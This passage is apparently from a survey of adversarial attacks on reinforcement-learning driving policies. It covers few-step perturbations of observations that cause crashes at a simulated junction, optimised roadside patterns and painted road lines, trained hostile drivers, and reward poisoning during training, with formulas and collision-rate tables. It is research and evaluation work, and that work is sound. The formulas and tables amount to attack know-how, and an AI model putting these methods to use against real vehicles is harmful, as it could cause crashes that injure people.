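The attacker interferes when the policy's preference $c(o)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, and computes a change that makes the policy choose the action it had ranked last. A Q-network does not output probabilities, so the attacker first converts each value $Q$ into $e^{Q}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all actions. In the left-turn example, "wait" had a value of 2.0 and "go" had a value of 1.9. Their probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.475, a difference of 0.05, so the attacker does nothing. If the van is closer and "go" has a value of −6, the preference exceeds 0.999.

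The rule treats a wide gap between actions as a sign that choosing the wrong one would be harmful, but a wide gap also takes a larger change to close. In five Atari games, altering 25% of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as altering all of them.

Attacking when the policy strongly prefers one action works less well in driving. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. It tended to select steps on a straight, where the policy was earning high rewards and had strong preferences, but where a steering error did little harm. They also tried predicting the damage. A network predicted where the car would be three steps later for each of 200 steering angles, and the attacker interfered only if one of those angles would move the car far enough across the road.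 This method tended to select steps near a corner, and altering one step did as much damage as altering about 80 under the older rule, in episodes of 400 steps. But the attacker has to define damage for each task, and distance from the centre of the road would be a poor measure at a junction.

### Learning the timing under a cap

The same team also trained an attacker by RL to choose both the moment and the action, with a limit on the number of changes. They tested this version on Atari games and simulated robots. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied the idea to driving. Their attacker solves a capped optimisation problem, which can be written as

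$$\max_{x,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{o}_t = o_t + x_t\delta_t,\quad |\delta_t| \le \epsilon,\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the car collides at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The switch $x_t$ is 1 if the attacker interferes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\Gamma$ is the maximum number of steps at which the attacker can interfere. In an episode of 30 steps, there are over a billion ways to set the switches. Allowing interference at no more than five steps leaves 174,437, but the attacker must also choose a target acceleration for each selected step, and the traffic reacts to what the car does.

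Fan and colleagues use PPO to train the attacker instead of searching through these combinations. At each step, the attacker receives the policy's observation, the acceleration the policy would choose if undisturbed, and the number of changes left. The number left matters because an opportunity that justifies using one of four remaining changes may not justify using the last one. The attacker outputs whether to interfere and which acceleration to induce, and a gradient method then computes the change to the observation. During training, the episode ends as soon as the attacker uses its last change, so it gets no reward for a crash after that point. This may be one reason the trained attackers seldom used all their changes.

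The attacker receives a reward only for causing collisions. The learned attack by Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead uses the victim's reward with the sign reversed. In the left-turn task, that would reward the attacker more for keeping the car stationary than for making it crash. The victim receives its speed divided by 15 at each step and loses 1 for a collision, so its total is 26 if it drives at 13 metres per second for 30 steps, about 14 if it crashes at step 17, and 0 if it stands still.

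This argument is strongest when the attacker can interfere at every step. An attacker limited to three changes can't keep a car stationary for long, but a crash deprives the victim of all its later rewards. The reversed reward might therefore lead this attacker towards collisions too. *Less is More* has no experiment that compares the two.

### Results at a simulated left turn

Fan and colleagues tested the attack in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at a junction without traffic lights. The policy receives 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of each of six nearby vehicles. It chooses only the car's acceleration. Episodes last at most 30 steps, and each collision rate comes from 100 test episodes.

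The team trained victim policies with PPO, SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL. SAC and TD3 are actor-critic methods that learn from stored experience, and FNI-RL is designed for safer driving. The table shows the results for changes computed with FGSM, with the average number of altered observations per episode in brackets.

| Victim | No attack | Random target actions, every step | Learned target actions, every step | Learned target actions and timing, capped |
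|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

For the PPO policy, learning which action to induce raised the collision rate from 46% to 98%. Learning when to interfere then cut the number of changes from 17 to about 2 and lowered the collision rate by only two percentage points. PGD gave similar results, with capped collision rates between 89% and 98%. When the attacker could override the acceleration directly, the PPO policy crashed in every episode after 1.6 overrides on average, so being limited to changing the observation weakened the attack only slightly.

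The PPO policy's average return was only slightly higher under random target actions (16.9) than under the capped attack (15.7), although the capped attack caused twice as many collisions. Random targets slowed the car from 13.1 to 9.8 metres per second, which lowered the return even without a crash.

The attack also causes more collisions in heavier traffic, because a car that enters the junction at the wrong moment is more likely to hit another vehicle. In the main test, the probability of a new vehicle each second was 0.5. When it was lowered to 0.3, the capped attack caused collisions in 64% to 84% of episodes, depending on the victim and the gradient method, and when it was raised to 0.7, in 88% to 98%.

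### Where the gradients come from

The part of Fan and colleagues' attack that learns the timing and the target action is black-box, since it needs only the victim's reactions. They call the whole attack black-box, but it also uses FGSM and PGD, which need the gradient of some network.

An attacker without the victim's gradient could compute one on a surrogate, as Huang and colleagues did, or estimate it with 52 queries, two for each of the 26 numbers. *Less is More* describes neither. Later papers from the same group are clearer. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, list the victim's policy among the inputs to the function that generates the changes. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* and in the work of Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

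$$\big\| a^{*} - \pi(o+\delta) \big\|^2$$

where $a^{*}$ is the target action and $\pi$ is the victim's own policy. Following the gradient of this expression requires the victim's parameters. The 2024 attack probably worked the same way, so the 96% is best read as a white-box result. A black-box version may be feasible with so few inputs, but its collision rate could be lower.

The attacker also needs write access to the 26 numbers, and FGSM can alter all of them at once, including the car's own speed. Fan and colleagues consider overriding the acceleration unrealistic because it requires higher privileges, but rewriting the policy's input also requires a break-in. They call the attack stealthy because it makes so few changes, but they did not test it against a detector.

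### Starting from attacks that already worked

A cap makes the attacker harder to train. With only four changes per episode, it seldom causes a crash by chance in early training, so it has few successes to learn from. The expert-guided attack that Fan, Lei and Chang published in June 2025 begins with successes from earlier attackers. The team collected runs of the 2024 method that ended in collisions and used behaviour cloning to train a set of networks, the "expert", to imitate them. PPO then trains a new attacker, with a penalty for departing from the expert:

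$$\beta_e \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{adv}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{expert}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight $\beta_e$ shrinks as the attacker's results improve, so a mediocre expert doesn't limit the attacker for long. Against a PPO victim, this mediocre expert caused collisions in 51% of left turns and only 16% of motorway merges.

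The team tested the attack in SUMO on the left turn and on a merge from a slip road. The table shows collision rates for at most four changes and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, averaged over five trained attackers. Without an attack, each victim crashed in at most 2% of episodes.

| Victim | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, with expert | Merge, no expert | Merge, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
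| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

Guidance from the expert raises the average across the six cases from 64.0% to 72.4%, but most of the gain comes from the TD3 policy at the left turn. Without that case, the average rises only from 69.0% to 70.7%. The results of the five unguided attackers also varied widely in that case, so the expert may mainly prevent failed training runs. A simpler method, which added the penalty for departing from the expert to the attacker's reward, reached 79.8% in the same case. At the merge, the expert made the attack on the TD3 policy less effective.

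### Other victims and another simulator

*Less is More* trained each victim policy for only 12,000 steps, which can be as few as 400 episodes. Without any attack, the PPO policy crashed in 10% of test episodes, and in 32% when traffic was light. The attack might therefore have worked so well only because the victim policies already drove poorly.

Later experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Wei and colleagues mainly studied a defence that concentrates training on critical moments, but they also attacked PPO policies that never crashed without an attack. They ran 500 test episodes for each trained policy. The table compares the results for PPO at the left turn.

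| Experiment | Cap | $\epsilon$ | Collisions without attack | Collisions with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (2024) | not given | not given | 10% | 96% |
| Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), no expert | 4 | 0.05 | 2% | 55% |
| Wei and colleagues (2026) | 5 | 0.03 | 0% | 82% |
| Wei and colleagues (2026) | 5 | 0.05 | 0% | 87% |
| Wei and colleagues (2026) | 5 | 0.07 | 0% | 90% |

A handful of changes is enough to make a PPO policy crash in most episodes of this task, but the crash rate varies between papers. It was 55% in one and 87% in another, with the same $\epsilon$ and nearly the same cap. The teams trained their victims and attackers differently, so we can't assume that the extra change allowed by the higher cap explains the gap.

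The size of each change matters as well as the number. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, an attacker who could interfere at every step caused collisions in 0.6% of episodes against SAC when $\epsilon$, the limit on each change, was 0.01, and in 65% when it was 0.03. If the software divides distances by its 200-metre range for tracking other vehicles, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 allows an error of 10 metres, which a van travelling at 12 metres per second covers in 0.8 seconds.

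All these driving results come from one research group at Beijing Jiaotong University, and most involve the same junction. In related work from elsewhere, *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2023) describes an attacker that decides when to alter camera images. The attacker was tested on simulated vehicles and a small indoor drone.

The Beijing group moved to CARLA, a simulator with realistic camera images, for its newest experiment. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) trained a PPO policy for 440,000 steps to steer and accelerate using a camera image, the car's speed and a planned route. The policy crashed in 6.8% of episodes without an attack. An attacker that learned when to apply PGD raised this to only 16.8%, despite altering 29 observations per episode, out of at most 50. This attack was a baseline for their own method, so a better-tuned version might cause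 more crashes.

Their own method needs no gradients. It replaces either the image or the numerical inputs with the version from ten steps earlier, so the policy receives a current picture with an old speed and route, or the reverse. When the attacker chose at random when to attack and which input to replace, the policy crashed in 4.0% of episodes, no more than without an attack. When the attacker learned to make both choices, the policy crashed in 35.6%. Good timing therefore made a large difference in CARLA too, but the attacker used about 24 changes per episode, roughly ten times as many as at the SUMO junction.

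## Physical objects and other road users as the means of attack

An attacker outside the car can change what its sensors record by putting an object beside the road, painting the road surface or driving another vehicle, but can't edit the policy's input directly. The attack therefore has to work through a camera or radar, and keep working while the car moves.

### One pattern for a whole drive

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a policy trained with an actor-critic method in CarRacing, a simple driving simulation that shows the track from above. The policy receives the last four grey-scale images and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The attacker places a rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels beside the track and picks a target image, such as one in which the car has left a straight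 road on the right. The attacker then searches for grey values for the rectangle's 750 pixels that bring the car to the target situation within 25 steps.

An attacker with access to the input can compute a new change for every observation. A printed pattern stays the same, but its position and angle in the image change as the car moves. A dark patch that steers the car right at step 5 may steer it left at step 15. Each change in steering also alters the car's path, which changes every later view of the pattern. The attacker therefore has to optimise the pattern over the whole drive.

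Let $p$ be the pattern, $w_t(p)$ the pattern as it appears at step $t$, and $m_t$ a mask that is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The policy receives

$$\hat{o}_t = (1-m_t)\odot o_t + m_t \odot w_t(p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $o^{*}$ as the target picture, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| o_t - o^{*} \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t = \pi(\hat{o}_t),\quad o_{t+1} = f(o_t, a_t)$$

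The function $f$ is a dynamics model that predicts the next image from the current one and the action. The attacker needs it because the simulator provides no gradients. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a neural network as this model on drives with random noise added to the policy's actions, because a car under attack ends up in places that an undisturbed car never visits. A second model tracks the car's position, speed and steering angle, which determine where the pattern appears in the image. Both models are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how each grey value in the pattern affects the drive and adjust the pattern 1,000 times.

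The table compares the optimised pattern with a random one. The change in the action is a mean squared error, and the return is the total reward over the 25 steps.

| Road ahead | Change in action, random | Change in action, optimised | Return lost, random | Return lost, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | 17.7% |
| Left bend | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | 32.3% |
| Right bend | 0.046 | 0.062 | 10.7% | 32.2% |

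The car reached the target location in all three cases, though not the target orientation. On the straight road, it ended up partly off the track, although the target picture showed it completely off.

The pattern was conspicuous, with a budget of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows almost any shade from black to white. With a budget of 0.1, the optimised pattern changed the action no more than the random one did. Huang and colleagues needed a budget of only 0.001 to halve many Atari scores, but they could alter every pixel at every step.

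The pattern also had to remain in view. It worked as well or better when the team moved it towards the track, but less well when they moved it away and part of it left the picture. They didn't report a test on other stretches of track, and the optimisation restarted from the same scene each time. The attacker needs the policy's parameters to compute the gradients, so the attack is white-box even though the attacker stays outside the car. But it requires no tampering with training, unlike a backdoor that responds to a planted trigger.

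### Painted lines, and two kinds of victim

Black lines painted on the road can also make a policy fail, and an attacker can find effective patterns without gradients by trying them in a simulator. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) did this in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* with two camera-based policies that came with CARLA, one trained by imitating human demonstrations and the other by RL with the actor-critic method A3C. Some patterns made both policies leave their lane or the road, and the RL policy failed more often.

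That is weak evidence that RL itself makes a policy easier to attack, because the RL policy was already the worse driver in unfamiliar scenes and the two networks differed in more than their training. The longer follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), therefore concentrates on the imitation policy, so its more striking figures provide little evidence about RL.

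The follow-up used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next pattern. The outcome depended heavily on how the attacker measured success. Adding up the absolute differences in steering angle from the undisturbed drive counts swerves in both directions. If the attacker instead takes the more obvious approach of pushing the sum of the steering angles to one side, a swerve to the left can be almost cancelled by the car's correction to the right. The imitation policy was good at such corrections because its training had included random displacements of the car.

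| Manoeuvre | Collisions, sum of angles | Collisions, absolute differences | Entered opposite lane, sum of angles | Entered opposite lane, absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0% | 0% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| Straight | 0% | 7.5% | 1% | 77.3% |
| Right turn | 9.5% | 95.2% | 24.5% | 100% |

Each figure is a share of 600 simulated drives, most of which used a different pattern. The 95.2% therefore measures how easily the search finds harmful patterns at that turn, and a particular pair of lines might cause harm much less reliably. The results on the straight road are a warning to testers that the choice of measure matters, since 99% of the drives were safe with the first measure and only 22.7% with the second.

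Right turns were the easiest to attack. An analysis of the network's activations suggested that it responded to the lines as it would to the kerb or barrier in a left turn, and so steered left. Boloor and colleagues also tried to divert the car onto a road of the attacker's choice without any collision or lane violation. This worked in 25.9% of attempts to make the car drive straight on instead of turning right, but in none of the attempts to make it turn left instead of driving straight on.

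### Training the other driver

Another vehicle gives the attacker something that moves and can respond to the victim. The standard way to train one comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who worked with simulated robots in two-player games. Normally both players learn, and each faces an opponent that keeps changing. As in the learned attacks on observations, a victim whose policy is fixed becomes part of the attacker's environment:

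$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the next state when the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_v$, and $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy. In this black-box attack, the attacker's actions are now physical movements, and everything the victim observes is true.

In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. A blocker using an adversarial policy won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training the adversarial policy took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

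Gleave and colleagues confirmed that the blocker won by affecting what the runner observed. When they replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial policy, though it did worse against an ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the runner's falls.

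The team then retrained the runner against the adversarial policy, which cut that policy's win rate from 87% to about 10% and may have removed the runner's original confusion. But when they trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won by tripping the runner, at least as often as the first attacker had won before the retraining.

Gleave and colleagues chose these games because each has one winner and one loser. They point out that driving relies on cooperation, so other road users may be able to exploit even the best possible policy.

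### A hostile car at a junction

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *VCAT*, applied the method to driving. They used highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, with one attacking car and one victim at a junction. The victim's policy was fixed, and PPO trained the attacker. Crashes were so rare at first that plain PPO had little to learn from, so the team added two further signals:

- A network estimates the victim's expected return in each situation, using a guessed reward for reaching the goal, driving smoothly and avoiding collisions. The attacker tries to lower this estimate.
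- The attacker earns a bonus for unfamiliar situations. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor where the attacker has little experience, and the size of the error sets the bonus.

The table gives the crash rates.

| Attacker | Crossing without lights | Right turn at lights | Left turn at lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting position | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
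| PPO | 21.6% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| PPO with estimate of victim's return | 22.2% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| PPO with estimate and bonus | 83.4% | 23.8% | 46.0% |

The estimate of the victim's return made almost no difference by itself. Most of the gain came from adding the bonus, which suggests that the weaker attackers missed many crashes because they explored too little. A low crash rate against a trained attacker is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the attacker has searched widely. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used PPO to train an attacking agent, which degraded a cooperative driving policy.

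Cai and colleagues then froze the attacker and retrained the victim against it. They also retrained victims against other attackers, including one trained with DDPG, a forerunner of TD3. Their results, converted to crash rates, are as follows.

| Victim retrained against | Tested against | Crossing without lights | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | VCAT attacker | 83.6% | 23.2% | 42.9% |
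| DDPG attacker | VCAT attacker | 91.8% | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| VCAT attacker | Random starting positions | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| VCAT attacker | TD3 attacker | 3.0% | 10.8% | 6.3% |

The last row is encouraging because the victim had never encountered the TD3 attacker. The row above it is less encouraging because the original victim also crashed in only 1% to 2% of episodes with random starting positions. The table doesn't include a test against a new VCAT attacker trained against the retrained car, which is the kind of test the retrained runner failed. Until someone runs that test, the retraining has been shown to protect only against the attackers in the table.

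### Hazardous manoeuvres within the traffic rules

A hostile driver who rams the victim has caused a crash but has also damaged their own car and is clearly to blame. ACERO, a search tool from Purdue University, rules this out. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, required the attacking car to meet seven constraints. It must

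- obey signals and speed limits
- stay on the correct side of the road
- never brake and accelerate at once
- keep steering, throttle and braking below 60% of their maximum
- avoid hitting anyone
- keep a safe distance when following
- keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

The victim therefore has to hit something else, or leave the area where it may drive.

ACERO tries a set of possible commands in CARLA, rather than training a policy, and measures how close each command brings the victim to breaking a safety rule. For collisions, this margin is the time to collision minus the time needed to react or stop. For leaving the lane, it is the distance to the edge. The tool rewinds the simulation after each trial, discards commands that break a constraint and keeps the one that leaves the smallest margin. Then it repeats the process from the new position.

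The victims were openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, a full self-driving system. Neither is presented as an RL policy, so the results show what a rule-abiding attacker can do to complete driving software but are not direct evidence about RL. Each percentage below is the share of 500 tests in which the victim broke the rule.

| Rule | Victim | Basic scene | More traffic, varied weather |
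|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| Stay out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0% | 0% |
| Avoid stationary obstacles | Autoware | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| React to cars cutting in | Autoware | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| React to oncoming cars | Autoware | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| React to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 3.4% | 2.4% |

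Of 7,000 tests, 341 (4.9%) succeeded, and 73.3% of those ended in a collision. These rates are far below VCAT's, but the victims, the simulators and the constraints on the attacker all differ. The constraints probably account for part of the gap. When Song and colleagues lifted them in further tests, the search found 24 crashes between attacker and victim in car-following scenes and 27 in cut-in scenes. They didn't count these crashes as successful attacks.

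In one of the successful attacks, openpilot was following the attacker's car at about 36 kilometres per hour. The attacker braked, which brought the cars close together and hid the road ahead, then sped up and turned right. openpilot missed the bend, drove onto the pavement and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have remembered the bend, but openpilot used only a short history of camera images. In another attack, the attacker pretended to cut in front of Autoware near a parked police car. Autoware's prediction software transferred the attacker's expected path to the police car and predicted that the police car would turn out of the way, so Autoware drove into it.

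### Could the victim have avoided the crash?

A crash reveals a weakness in the victim only if some feasible response would have prevented it. This is easy to establish for a painted line or a roadside pattern, because it doesn't block the road and the victim can drive as if it weren't there. Another car can block the road, and then the victim may have no safe response.

Suppose the victim wants to turn left and needs three seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming car 30 metres away slows to 5 metres per second, as if to yield, and the victim starts to turn. If the other car then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 28.5 metres in those three seconds and just misses. At 4 metres per second squared, it covers 33 metres and hits the victim. The victim could always avoid such a crash by waiting, but a car that never trusts a yielding driver will never turn. The test therefore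 needs a standard of reasonable driving. It should also allow only responses that the victim could have chosen from what it had observed by then, because almost any crash looks avoidable to someone who knows what the attacker will do next.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, turned the idea into a simple automatic check. It looks at the last two seconds before the impact and calls the crash avoidable if, at any moment, the victim had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

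$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

The speed $v$ is in metres per second, the assumed maximum braking is 6.5 metres per second squared, and the safety margin is 1.5 metres. At 13 metres per second, the stopping distance is 14.5 metres. In CARLA, language models generated scenarios for the simulator's built-in autopilot, and on average 60% of the crashes passed the check. The share was 40% under one rule for the victim's speed and 80% under another. A search that produces many crashes may therefore include many that nobody could have prevented.

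Ghazal and colleagues call the check a heuristic, and it can misclassify both avoidable and unavoidable crashes. A car accelerating sideways at 6.5 metres per second squared takes about 1.2 seconds to move 5 metres, so free space that appears half a second before impact helps very little, yet the crash would count as avoidable. The two-second window causes the opposite error. A car driving at a constant 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle is 60 metres away when the window opens and needs 71 metres to stop. Unless the car has room to the side, the crash counts as unavoidable, even if the obstacle had been visible for ten seconds.

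Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on which manoeuvres count as feasible. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that braking is often not enough against dangerous drivers and that a car may have to swerve at the limit of its tyres' grip. A policy that can steer as well as control speed may avoid crashes that a speed-only policy cannot.

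A more convincing check is to repeat the attack against a better victim. Song and colleagues did this once, after tracing a crash with a stationary obstacle to an Autoware setting that disabled some of its braking. When they changed the setting and replayed the same attacker commands, Autoware avoided the crash. This proves that a safe response existed and identifies the fault. The blindfolded runner provides similar evidence, since it beat the opponent that had defeated the ordinary runner.

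Cai and colleagues report no check of this kind, so some of the 83.4% may be crashes that no driver could have prevented. They could have tested the retrained victim against the same VCAT attacker again. If it had seldom crashed, most of the original crashes would have been avoidable. Whether crashes are avoidable may matter for training too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares training against unrestricted attacks with training against "solvable" ones. With solvable attacks, the policy reached a crash rate below 16% in 27% fewer steps. Its final crash rate was 14.8%, compared with 16.0% with unrestricted attacks, a difference smaller than the variation between results.

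### From simulators to real cars

All these teams tested their attacks only in simulators, which differ a great deal in realism. CarRacing has no other traffic and shows the road from above, so it omits the perspective, glare and dirt that would alter a real camera's view of a roadside pattern. CARLA is more realistic, but the ACERO tests had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the collisions. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the gap between simulated and real vehicles substantial and complain that studies of attacks on sensors rarely establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous.

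Song and colleagues tested how well their attacks worked when conditions changed. They took one attack from each of 28 groups and repeated it in 14 kinds of weather. On average, an attack still worked in 37% of the weather conditions against openpilot and in 23% against Autoware. When they added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. They conclude that a human driver could carry out such attacks, though most attempts failed even with errors this small. An attacker who watched the victim and corrected course might do better than one who replayed a recording, but the team didn't test this.

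The closest thing to evidence from a full-size car is a video that Song and colleagues cite. A vehicle passes a Tesla on Autopilot from the left, and the Tesla steers off the road until its driver intervenes. Song and colleagues describe the other driver as aggressive but not malicious. The incident makes such attacks plausible on real roads, but a video can't show whether perception, prediction or planning failed, or whether RL was involved.

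## Corrupted rewards and backdoors in training

An attacker who tampers with a policy's training can cause a crash without being near the car. One method is reward poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the rewards. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the only definition of good driving, so a policy that learns from false rewards can drive dangerously and still earn a high score. An attacker can also plant a backdoor during training.

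### How a false reward spreads

If an attacker adds $\delta_t$ to the reward, the Q-learning update becomes

$$Q(o_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(o_t,a_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o_{t+1},a') - Q(o_t,a_t) \right]$$

A single false reward moves the estimate by $\alpha\delta_t$, and later true rewards gradually undo the error. If the attacker adds the same amount to the reward every time the car takes that action, the error becomes permanent.

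The left turn can be treated as a single decision in which yielding earns a reward of 1.0 and going earns 0.6. Going starts 0.4 behind, so an attacker who wants it to earn 0.1 more than yielding must shift the difference by 0.5. The attacker can do this in several ways.

| Change | Reward for yielding | Reward for going | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower yielding by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | When the car yields |
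| Raise going by 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | When the car goes |
| Change both by 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Every time |

The size of the attack is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. To teach a car not to yield, lowering the reward for yielding takes a smaller total change than raising the reward for going, because the car yields less often as it learns. Suppose the car yields in half of the early episodes but in only 2% of the late ones, when it yields only through random exploration. If the attacker changes each targeted reward by 0.5, lowering the reward for yielding takes an average change of 0.25 per episode at first and 0.01 later, compared with 0.25 and 0.49 for raising the reward for going.

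The attack can also change what the car does before it reaches the junction. Suppose that one step earlier the car chooses between a street that leads to the junction and a detour worth 0.7. The step itself earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Before the attack, the best action at the junction is worth 1.0, so the street is worth 0.9. Afterwards the best action is going, which is worth 0.6, so the street is worth only 0.54. The car takes the detour and never makes the dangerous turn. The attacker therefore has to lower the reward for the detour too, by more than 0.16. Changes in value pass back through earlier steps, multiplied by 0.9 at each one, so a false reward at one junction can alter choices much earlier in the drive.

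### Making a target policy optimal at the least cost

The attacker's aim is to make the car learn a particular policy, the target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost as the average change in reward per step, plus a fixed penalty for every step on which the learner departs from the target. An attacker who knows the environment can subtract an amount $\Delta(s,a)$ from each reward and solve

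$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{s,a}|\Delta(s,a)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi^\dagger} \ge \rho^{\pi} + m \ \text{ for all } \pi \ne \pi^\dagger, \qquad \Delta(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) = 0$$

Here $\rho$ is a policy's expected return under the altered rewards, and $m$ is the margin by which the target must win. The last condition leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, as in the first row of the table above. Rakhsha and colleagues had derived the solution in 2020. For every action $a$ other than the target action, it is

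$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) + \frac{m}{\mu(s,a)}\right)$$

$Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$ is the true return from taking action $a$ once and following the target policy afterwards, and $V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$ is the true return from following it throughout. The first two terms give the advantage the attacker has to cancel. $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the car spends in state $s$ if it takes $a$ there and follows the target policy everywhere else. In the one-decision case $\mu$ is 1, and the formula gives 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. In a state the car visits a tenth as often, the last term is ten times as large, because a mistake there has less effect on the whole drive's return.

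This attack works on any "no-regret" learner, meaning one that makes mistakes on a shrinking share of its steps. If the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of steps, 10,000 steps contain about 100 mistakes and a million contain about 1,000. If the attacker makes a change of size 0.5 at each mistake, the average change per step is 0.005 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. Attacking a better learning algorithm therefore requires less change per step, because the algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward sooner.

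### How large the false rewards must be

A real attacker may have to keep each change small. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change each reward by at most $\Delta$. They proved that the estimates of a Q-learner eventually stay within a fixed distance of the correct values $Q^*$:

$$\big|Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

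The proof uses two hypothetical learners that take the same actions as the victim. One always receives $\Delta$ more than the true reward and the other always receives $\Delta$ less, so the victim's estimates stay between theirs. Both learners have consistent rewards, so the standard theory of Q-learning applies to them. One learner's estimates settle above $Q^*$ and the other's settle below it, each by $\Delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

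If an attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, poisoning must fail when $\Delta$ is small enough. The attacker can lower the value of the best action and raise that of another, which closes a gap of at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the smallest gap in any state is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no attacker with $\Delta$ below 0.002 can change the final policy. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a successful attack always exists when $\Delta$ is above $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse. They do this by raising the values of target actions, lowering those of the other actions, and working backwards to the rewards that would produce these values. For a gap of 0.4, this upper threshold is 0.398, about 200 times the lower one. The theory doesn't cover the range between the two thresholds, although attacks in the team's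 experiments succeeded somewhat below the upper one.

These thresholds assume a finite table of states and actions that the learner can keep exploring. The attacker knows the environment and can watch the victim's estimates change. An adaptive attack, which uses this knowledge, can be much faster than one with fixed false rewards.

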